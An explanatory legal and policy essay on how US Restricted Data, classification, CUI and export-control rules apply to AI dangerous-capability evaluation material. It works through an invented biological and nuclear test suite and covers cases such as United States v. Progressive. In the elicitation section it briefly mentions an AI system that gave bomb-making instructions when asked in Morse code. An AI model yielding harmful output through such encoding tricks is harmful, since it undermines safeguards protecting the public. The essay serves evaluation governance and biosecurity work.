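# Classification and export control as precedents for keeping AI evaluation material secret

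## Hazardous evaluation material and the secrecy rules that could cover it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something gravely harmful or help a person do it. The usual subjects are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, grade its output against an answer key or against human experts, and pass the result to whoever decides on the model's release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of test from an alignment evaluation, which measures whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

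Many leading developers have committed to running such tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting the tests, traces these commitments to the companies' own safety policies, voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

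A good test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon contains a fair amount of what a weapon-maker needs to know, so parts of it have to be kept secret. Governments were keeping dangerous knowledge secret long before anyone tested language models. The American rules matter most here because most of the leading developers are American.

### What an outsider could learn from each part

Evaluation material means everything a dangerous-capability test uses or produces: the threat model, the questions, the answer key, the elicitation method, the transcripts, the scores and the write-up. These vary widely in how much they would reveal if released.

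A threat model describes who might cause the harm and by what route. Companies publish threat models in outline, which is harmless. Meta's safety framework, for instance, names two outcomes for chemical and biological risk: actors of low or moderate skill gaining medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled actors gaining high-impact biological ones. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests meant to inform judgements about both, including private tests on workflows that map directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. But a threat model detailed enough to write those private tests from would save an outsider a lot of planning, because it would break the route into steps and mark the ones that experts consider hardest.

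The questions show which facts and skills the experts think matter, and they can also be used as training data. Shevlane and colleagues warned that other actors could fine-tune (further train) their own models on an evaluation dataset to improve them at the tasks it covers.

Even a question that has nothing to do with weapons can be worth hiding, because a later model may train on it once it reaches the public web. The model's score then measures memory more than ability. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private for this reason. But classification law is based on damage to national security, and it is hard to argue that a spoiled test causes such damage.

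Hiding the questions completely can make results hard to interpret, as with the private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" described in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of such reports, found that readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple recall or something harder. The reviewers suggested publishing one example question with a sample answer, which would give away very little.

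An answer key is probably more dangerous than the questions it answers, because it provides expert confirmation of which claims about pathogens are correct. That confirmation is much scarcer than the claims themselves, which are easy to find online.

The elicitation method is whatever evaluators do to bring out a model's full capabilities, such as wording prompts carefully, training the model further or giving it software tools. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a bad actor could reuse these techniques on similar models, and urged particular care with techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research aims, treats some research on capability testing as an area of mutual interest, but methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities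 as possibly too sensitive to share. Such a method can be short enough to describe in one line. The statement gives the example of a recent system that consistently produced bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

Transcripts record what the evaluators typed and what the model wrote. How dangerous they are depends on how capable the model is. A weak model produces pages of mistakes, while a strong one may produce a correct answer with all its working, perhaps including points missing from the answer key. Nobody knows which it will be until the test has run, so any secrecy level officials set beforehand is partly a guess.

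Shevlane and colleagues put results, which include scores, first in their list of hazardous information. A result can show that a new offensive technology works and so attract investment in it. They recalled the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. That worry is partly out of date for biology, where the general fact is already public. Bengio and colleagues state openly that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of weapons-relevant knowledge, and that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Scores broken down by step would still be sensitive, because they would show a reader which model to use for which task. Shevlane and colleagues also feared that a developer who saw from competitors' scores that it was falling behind would cut back on safety to catch up.

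The write-up combines and explains these parts, so it can pose the hazards of all of them. It is also the part outsiders need most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that details of a company's internal tests help external evaluators interpret their own findings and check the company's safety claims, but that disclosing those details raises security risks. A company that puts security first may offer only a high-level description.

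Shevlane and colleagues also listed models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous in order to study them. They compared the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new abilities, and thought it might need very high security.

### How law and classification limit testing now

The most direct way to measure biological risk is an uplift study. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each group performs a task. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who run or publish a study using a real weapons task may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

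Researchers therefore often use what Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. This is sensible, since a harmless task leaves less to hide. But researchers then have to argue that an AI system that helps with the harmless task would also help with the harmful one, and the data that might settle the argument are often secret, especially data on states' use of AI. Developers also report their results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Bengio and colleagues conclude that all this adds to an already substantial uncertainty about the size of the chemical and biological risks.

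For nuclear weapons, government specialists have taken part in the testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, had been testing the model Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in a top-secret environment. The company and the agency later built a classifier, a program that sorts worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and has deployed the classifier on ordinary Claude traffic. This arrangement depends on a willing agency that already holds the secrets, so it does not protect a developer who writes nuclear questions on its own.

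### An invented example suite

The rules are easier to compare on a single case. The following test is invented, and it has no technical content.

Suppose a private developer in the United States owns a suite of 110 questions. One hundred are biological, with five on each of 20 steps, and the other ten are nuclear. Twelve evaluators run the suite, and four are not "US persons", a legal term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. A British institute is a partner in the work.

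The ten nuclear questions could be secret by law regardless of who wrote them. The biological questions might be harmless individually but hazardous as a full set arranged by step. Export control is relevant to the four evaluators even if they never leave California, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Sending the file to the British institute would be an ordinary export.

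### Four regimes compared

American secrecy law comes from more than one source. The Congressional Research Service (2023), in *The Protection of Classified Information*, traces presidential classification to an order Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940, and notes that Congress created a separate regime for Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act. Restricted Data covers information on nuclear weapons, special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material in energy production.

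Everything else that officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret is classified national security information. It is governed by Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The Energy Department's regulations still cited that order in June 2026, according to the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal rules. A second Obama order, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (CUI, 2010), replaced a patchwork of agency markings for material that needs protection but is not classified. Export control consists mainly of two sets of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military items and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for items with both civilian and military uses.

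| | Restricted Data | Classified national security information | Export control | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may impose it | Congress, through the Atomic Energy Act; the Energy Department decides what falls within the definition | Officials with original classification authority | The State Department (ITAR) and the Commerce Department (EAR) | Federal agencies, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits protection |
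| On whose information | Anyone's, including private work | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it | Anyone's, including private work | The government's, and what others create or hold on its behalf |
| What triggers it | The subject matter | An official's decision that the information fits a listed category and that disclosure could damage national security | Transfer abroad, or to a foreign person, of information about a controlled item | A match with an approved category of sensitive information |
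| Who may then have access | People with the right clearance and a need-to-know | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know | US persons; foreign persons under a licence or where the rules require none | Anyone with a lawful government purpose |
| Penalty | Up to life in prison for disclosure intended to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation; up to ten years for disclosure with reason to believe it will do so | Loss of clearance or job; up to ten years in prison for many Espionage Act offences, and more for aiding a foreign government | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per wilful violation; civil fines | No criminal penalty of its own; discipline, contract remedies and any penalty in the underlying law |

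The row on ownership matters most for AI developers. Suppose the company in the example wrote its 100 biological questions with its own money and shared them with no agency. No official could classify them under Executive Order 13526, however dangerous they were, because the government neither owns nor controls them and nobody produced them for it. They could not be designated CUI either, for the same reason. The ten nuclear questions could still be Restricted Data, because the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations already provided for Restricted Data that private persons generate without a government contract.

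So legal secrecy corresponds only loosely to danger. A nuclear question of modest value to a bomb-maker may be classified from the moment it is written, while a privately held biological question that is far more useful to a weapon-maker may be subject only to export control. Export control depends mainly on the recipient's nationality and location. Under those rules alone, the eight evaluators who are US persons could read the whole suite.

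### Executive Order 14409

All four regimes are older than the testing of frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which deals with such testing directly, but only for cyber capabilities.

Section 3 of the order gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to carry out two tasks, with the National Security Agency (NSA) acting for War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for Homeland Security. One was to create a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate",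 which gives them wide discretion.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with three uses for developers:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, under requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
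- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will have early access.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Under a further clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) identifies possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and a risk that sensitive model details will attract attackers to federal systems. It also mentions a much less voluntary measure, the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

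The order avoids the ownership problem because the government builds the benchmark itself, so it can classify the questions, the answers and the threshold under the ordinary rules. Outsiders therefore cannot check any of them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. This objection is strong, and it is stronger while the framework remains unpublished, as it was in September when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

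The benchmark does not help the developer in the example. Its 110 questions are biological and nuclear, so their legal status still depends on the four older regimes.

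## Deciding whether nuclear test questions are secret by law

The developer in the example should check its ten nuclear questions first, because they may already be Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

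Because the definition of Restricted Data says "all data", it applies regardless of who produced the data, where the author found them or whether anyone stamped the page. Read literally, it covers a weapon design that a private person works out from library books. Lawyers call this the born-secret doctrine. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis by Zhang and Henderson from Princeton University, contrasts it with ordinary classified information, which is open until an official makes it secret. A marking on Restricted Data only warns the reader, because the subject matter already makes the information secret.

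### From the Manhattan Project to the 1954 Act

The doctrine began during the war. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic-energy information in the Manhattan Project was "born classified", and officials gave little thought to principles until near the end of the war, when they began considering what to release. Congress kept the project's strict controls in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and gave Restricted Data its name and first definition, according to Quist's history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

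The 1954 Act relaxed the test for release. The Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information* gives both versions. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would create "undue risk". Almost any nuclear fact might do some slight harm, so the newer wording lets officials accept a small danger to benefit science or industry.

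Information can also leave the Restricted Data category and stay secret. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons into a misleadingly named category, Formerly Restricted Data. Officials then protect it much like ordinary classified information, although the US Code (2021) still forbids sending it to another country except under a formal agreement, such as the one with Britain.

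### The Energy Department's current rules

The detailed rules are in Part 1045 of the department's regulations. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* gives the text as of July 2026. The rules apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, including people with no connection to the government. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise.

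The Director can classify information only if it fits the definition and its release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk. The Director considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would significantly help a country or terrorists get a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information.

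The rules also contain two public lists of subjects, one presumed secret and the other presumed open. Some entries are close neighbours, and the difference between them is usually one of detail:

| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions | Generic weapons effects |
| Production of nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions of processes and the theory behind them |
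| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where these are mainly useful for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors neither share nor require | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology |

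Basic science is also presumed open. These presumptions are only starting points, and the Director can depart from them.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone in the United States generated without a government contract. They must make the decision in writing, cannot delegate it, and must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not describe the information.

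The Secretary's power to decide whether a developer's questions are secret is hard to square with the born-secret doctrine. The decision may only confirm that the questions were secret from the moment they were written, or it may be what makes them secret, in which case private work is not born secret. The regulation does not settle which reading is correct. Relying on the second would be unwise, because the Act's ban on disclosing Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that harm will follow has no exception for private work.

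Restricted Data never becomes declassified just because time has passed. A leak does not declassify it either, though officials will consider releasing it if the leak is authoritative enough. The Department of Energy reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone can propose a declassification.

A rule in the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended the Part 1045 regulations in July 2031 unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after adverse comments, but according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a companion proposal with the same aim could still go ahead. If Part 1045 expired, the Act would still apply, but a private author would have fewer published rules for interpreting it.

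### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known test of the doctrine against a private author came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, he maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources.

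On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Secret Restricted Data. They asked the magazine not to publish it and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March and obtained a temporary restraining order the next day.

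On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* According to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the injunction covered only the parts of the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data and was to last until a full trial.

The defendants argued that the information was already public. Warren accepted that some of it was, but the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm. He also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble the information, since the author had to recognise which facts mattered, ask the right questions and guess correctly. He recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

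Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because the work needs a large industrial base and many skilled people. He thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding approaches that fail. To show how much time a mistake can waste, he described a French team of the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction left out the further fissions that make it a chain. The omission looks elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year.

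Warren then distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that the earlier material was historical, that the government had shown little harm from its publication beyond embarrassment, and that Congress had passed a specific statute that applied in the new case. He read the statute's ban on communicating Restricted Data to include publishing it in a magazine. A column in the New York Law Journal disputed that reading on the grounds that national security statutes typically distinguish "communicating" from "publishing" and that the government had lost the same argument in the Pentagon Papers case.

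Warren's final argument was that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly permitting publication could lead to irreversible nuclear annihilation. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because Warren relied on the worst imaginable outcome and said little about how likely a single article was to cause it. The same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything on the subject.

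Warren was uneasy about the result and offered the parties mediation before he issued the order. The idea of mediation came from the Federation of American Scientists, whose brief predicted that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would raise the same conflict.

The injunction did not keep the subject secret for long. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, set out ideas similar to Morland's in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which the newspaper *Madison Press Connection* printed on 16 September 1979. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), with a one-word ruling on 1 October.

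So no higher court decided whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret. Warren had held that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad, but his opinion binds no other court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but expect any such scheme to face the same First Amendment objection.

### The questions, the answers and the grader's tick

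Each of the ten questions in the example has an entry in the answer key, an answer from the model, and a grader's judgement of whether that answer is right. Any of these three could be Restricted Data even if the question is not.

A question on basic physics or civilian reactors is probably not secret. A question about the critical steps of a production process is riskier, and the risk depends on how much its wording reveals. A question that describes most of a process and leaves out one step for the test-taker to supply still discloses the other steps. Multiple-choice questions are riskier still because the correct answer is among the options.

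An answer key may be classified even if every entry in it came from a library. Part 1045 requires a review of a document that incorporates possible Restricted Data from the open literature, because published works may contain information that is still classified.

The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not require a human author, so a model's correct answer could become Restricted Data on the developer's servers before any employee has read it. The transcript might then exist in logs and backups as well as in the evaluators' files. A wrong answer is much less useful to a weapon-maker, unless someone labels it as wrong, which rules out a possibility.

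The grader's tick contains no nuclear information, yet it may be the most revealing of the four items. Warren's point about blind alleys applies to it. Suppose three published accounts disagree about how to carry out one step. A reader who has found all three and has no reason to prefer any of them has a one-in-three chance of picking correctly. If a knowledgeable grader marks one as right, the reader can skip the other two, which might each have taken months to test.

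A longstanding Energy Department rule bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy of published information that is, or might be, Restricted Data. The stated reason is that a comment can do greater damage by confirming that the information is accurate or classified. The rule has to cover information that only might be Restricted Data because, if officials kept quiet only about real secrets, their silence would reveal which information was secret.

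The Progressive case shows how hard it is to suppress information without confirming it. By suing, the government signalled to readers that Morland had got something important right. Warren then reinforced that signal in his published findings, which described the article as more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature.

Even a total score can confirm answers. Suppose an outsider has the ten questions and can put them to the same model, which answers them the same way each time. A published score of ten out of ten confirms every answer. A score of seven leaves 120 possible combinations of right and wrong answers, but the outsider still knows that an answer picked at random is 70% likely to be correct. If the questions stay hidden, the outsider learns far less from the score about any particular fact.

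The value of a confirmation also depends on who gives it. A university physicist without access to secrets can offer only an informed opinion, while a government weapons scientist may know the answer. The developer therefore faces a trade-off, because the most reliable marks are also the ones that most need to stay secret.

### How the Act might apply to a model

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. In their view, if a developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces) on its own servers, it can filter the outputs, so perhaps only the outputs are secret. If the developer releases the weights and people can extract nuclear information from them, the weights themselves may be born secret, and nobody can recall them.

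They also consider what a developer must know to have broken the law. They read Warren as having more or less assumed that the publisher had "reason to believe" once he found the information harmful. A court that followed him might treat a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk as evidence that it had reason to expect harm. This would discourage developers from warning openly, because those who did so most would face the most evidence against them.

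Zhang and Henderson rate the chance of liability as high, which seems too confident. They rely mainly on one preliminary ruling that no appeal court reviewed and that they acknowledge is not binding. Judge Warren was also dealing in that case with people who had read the article, been told that it contained secrets and decided to publish it anyway. A developer that does not know what its model can produce is in a different position, at least until it runs the test.

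Zhang and Henderson have a stronger case when they ask the government for guidance. As of July 2026, Part 1045 has no provision on AI models, so the general rules apply. The NNSA chose a top-secret environment for its Claude tests, which suggests that officials think such tests can produce classified information. But Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials may work only for a handful of large companies, and they want a clear process for smaller developers too.

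### A procedure for private evaluators

The department restricts its classification guides, even the unclassified ones, to people who need them. A private evaluator therefore usually has to work from the public lists and a good deal of caution. A sensible order of work is this:

1. **Sort the topics before writing any questions.** Keep to subjects that are presumed unclassified, and drop or set aside anything that calls for the details of a weapon or of a critical production step.
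2. **Stop when a draft becomes more useful than its sources.** Warning signs include resolving a disagreement between published accounts, filling a gap that all of them leave, or needing a weapons specialist to say which answer is right. Stop before writing the answer key, and do not try the question on a model to see what happens.
3. **Contain what already exists.** Possible Restricted Data needs protection at the highest level it might turn out to have, and the rules require a working-paper marking until someone reviews it. An ordinary company network will not meet that standard, so the evaluator should stop copying, emailing or uploading the draft and get legal advice on securing it.
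4. **Ask the Director of the Office of Classification at the Energy Department.** Anyone may send written questions about the classification rules. The Director tries to answer within 60 days, and the regulation forbids retribution for asking. The first letter should describe the topic in general terms and request a secure way to submit the draft. It should not enclose the draft or ask whether an answer is correct.
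5. **Get a review before publication.** Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must first have the department review it. This applies to transcripts and write-ups as well as to questions.

For the developer in the example, this probably means keeping any of the ten questions that are clearly not secret and offering the rest of the nuclear work to the NNSA. The agency can write harder questions and have people who know the secrets grade the answers. The developer may then learn little more than whether its model needs stronger safeguards, which is enough to act on but not enough for an outsider to check the result.

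## Applying export-control rules to test material and the people who see it

The eight evaluators who are US persons can read all 100 biological questions. Export-control rules determine whether the other four can, and the two sets of regulations use slightly different definitions.

### Technical data, technology and release

The State Department's arms-export rules, the ITAR, control "technical data". As of August 2026, eCFR's *Technical data* defines this as information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, meaning an item on the US Munitions List. In biology, that list covers agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in the Lawfare article *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025).

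The Commerce Department's dual-use rules, the EAR, control "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The Commerce Control List names the items that matter most, including many pathogens and toxins that occur in nature. If export controls cover any of the developer's biological questions, they will usually do so through this list.

Releasing information takes very little. Under the ITAR text on the legal website Lexaris, a conversation, an email or a look at a revealing object is enough, and so is using a password or decryption key to open a file for a foreign person. The main provisions are these:

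| | ITAR (State Department) | EAR (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled information | Technical data, 22 CFR § 120.33 | Technology, 15 CFR § 772.1 |
| Release | § 120.56 | § 734.15 |
| Deemed export | § 120.50; counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency | § 734.13; counts as an export only to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
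| Public information | "Public domain", § 120.34 | "Published", § 734.7 |
| Fundamental research | § 120.34(a)(8); only at accredited American universities | § 734.8; companies can qualify too |

The Commerce and State Departments count nationality differently, which can change the outcome of a case. If an evaluator was once a Chinese citizen and is now a Canadian one, the Commerce Department treats a disclosure to her as an export to Canada, while the State Department treats it as an export to both Canada and China.

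The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) rule reorganised the ITAR definitions in September 2022, but many university guides still cite the older section numbers, such as § 120.11 for the public domain.

### Information that is already public

Both sets of rules exclude public information, since controlling it would achieve nothing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Commerce Department's text as of August 2026, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a public website, without restrictions on passing it on.

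The ITAR instead list the channels through which information can become public, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Websites are not on the list. Release "in any form" also counts, but only after the responsible government department has approved it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the same information can therefore be public under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

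The ITAR also exclude general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so many questions that test only background knowledge should fall outside the regulations.

### Directive 189 and the price of withholding results

The exclusion for fundamental research reflects National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed on 21 September 1985. Officials had feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some wanted to restrict conference papers and foreign students. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1982 that open science accounted for little of the damaging leakage.

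The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required federally funded fundamental research to be secret, the government was to classify it. Otherwise, agencies were to leave the research and its publication unrestricted, except where a statute provided for restrictions. This was meant to keep officials from creating a vague category of research that was unclassified but still restricted.

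A directive about federally funded work does not directly protect a privately funded developer, for whom the EAR exclusion is more useful. Section 734.8 excludes technology from the rules if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* page confirms that intent is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. Under § 734.7, researchers can also send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted.

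The exclusion depends on openness, so a developer can lose it by deciding to withhold results. Under a note to § 734.8, technology in a company's research results becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep that technology restricted or proprietary. Suppose the developer plans to publish its 100 questions, then holds back 30 as too dangerous. Any controlled technology in those 30 becomes subject to the rules when the developer decides to withhold them, while the other 70 remain excluded. If the developer later lifts the restriction, the exclusion can apply again.

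Nondisclosure agreements have a similar effect. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, warns its staff that research becomes subject to export control if they sign a nondisclosure agreement about it or let a sponsor decide which results they can publish. An evaluator working on a private weapons test has very probably signed a nondisclosure agreement.

A developer may take a hazardous biological answer outside the EAR by posting it online, but may need a licence to show an unpublished answer to a single foreign colleague. This is reasonable as a rule about trade secrets and public science, but it gives developers a poor incentive when the information itself is dangerous. A withheld question that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, but the developer has to check the rest of the rules to find out.

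### A licence for a scientific paper

The Netherlands had a long dispute about where research ends and export begins. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, reported that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. He submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing it without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reviewing a revised version.

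The original recommendation could have made it legally harder to share the missing details with scientists tracking bird flu abroad, who might have needed them. An American institution that withheld such methods from publication could no longer have relied on the research exclusion for them, and might have needed licences to send them to foreign colleagues.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the full manuscript to *Science*, because European dual-use rules controlled technology for producing the virus. He regarded the requirement as censorship and at first said he would publish without a licence. He applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and the paper appeared in June.

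Erasmus went to court over whether it had needed the licence. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. The European regulation exempted basic scientific research only if it was not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The judges decided that Fouchier's work had such an aim. They also rejected the argument that his methods were already public, because he had chosen and combined them in a new way. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the Haarlem judgment aside on procedural grounds, since Erasmus had received its licence, and did not decide whether the licence had been required.

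American dual-use rules are clearer. According to official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a researcher does not need a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal for review, because the researcher intends the paper to be published. The current § 734.7 keeps that rule.

The American exclusion depends on what researchers plan to do with their results, while the Dutch court in Haarlem looked at why they did the research. A dangerous-capability test clearly has a practical aim, so on that court's reading a European evaluator could need a licence to publish controlled details that an American could publish without one.

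### A decision procedure

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts with whether the rules apply, then covers the general prohibitions and the licence exceptions. A developer whose material might fall under several regimes can work through four questions for each test item.

1. **Which list covers the information?** Information on making a militarised agent points to the ITAR, and information on producing a listed pathogen or toxin points to the EAR. If the answer is unclear, the State Department can make a formal determination, and it is safer to treat the item as ITAR data until then. A bare total score is probably not controlled, because nobody needs it to produce anything.
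2. **Is the information already public?** The developer should record a source for each claim. It should also check that the connection between claims is public, since two published facts may combine into an unpublished method.
3. **Who will receive it?** The developer needs each person's citizenships, past and present, and their immigration status. Anyone who can open the file counts, including contractors and system administrators. Under the ITAR, sending unclassified data abroad with strong end-to-end encryption need not be an export, but giving a foreign person the key requires authorisation.
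4. **Does that person need a licence, or does an exemption apply?** If a licence is necessary, the disclosure has to wait.

The fourth answer varies widely for biology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* requires a licence to export production technology for most listed pathogens and toxins, except to members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. Bloomfield and colleagues count 43 members, including most Western allies. Production technology for the toxins ricin and saxitoxin requires a licence for every destination, including Britain and Canada.

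The ITAR are stricter. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* lists the general exemptions as of June 2026, and none covers safety testing. There are exemptions for disclosures that the Defense Department requests in writing, for some government contracts, and for full-time foreign employees of American universities. A private company testing its own model will rarely qualify for any of them.

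The ten nuclear questions need separate treatment because the Energy Department controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear material under its own rules, 10 CFR Part 810. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* notes that those rules have their own exclusions for public information. None of the four foreign evaluators should see a nuclear question until the department decides whether it is Restricted Data.

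### What the four foreign evaluators may see

Suppose the four evaluators are citizens of Britain, Germany, Canada and South Africa, and the Canadian used to be a Chinese citizen. None is an American permanent resident or refugee, and none is on a government list of restricted people. Of their four countries of citizenship, only South Africa is outside the Australia Group.

| Item | British and German evaluators | Canadian evaluator, formerly a Chinese citizen | South African evaluator |
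|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer taken entirely from a public textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert's unpublished answer on producing most listed pathogens (EAR) | Yes | Yes | With a Commerce licence |
| The same, for ricin or saxitoxin (EAR) | With a Commerce licence | With a Commerce licence | With a Commerce licence |
| The same, for a militarised agent (ITAR) | With a State Department licence | Licence required and likely to be refused | With a State Department licence |
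| Transcript that nobody has yet checked | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

A test question taken from a textbook is an easy case under export-control rules because the information is public, even if the developer has reworded the question and keeps the test private. This holds only if the rewording adds nothing, since an expert's improvement on the textbook's answer may be unpublished technology.

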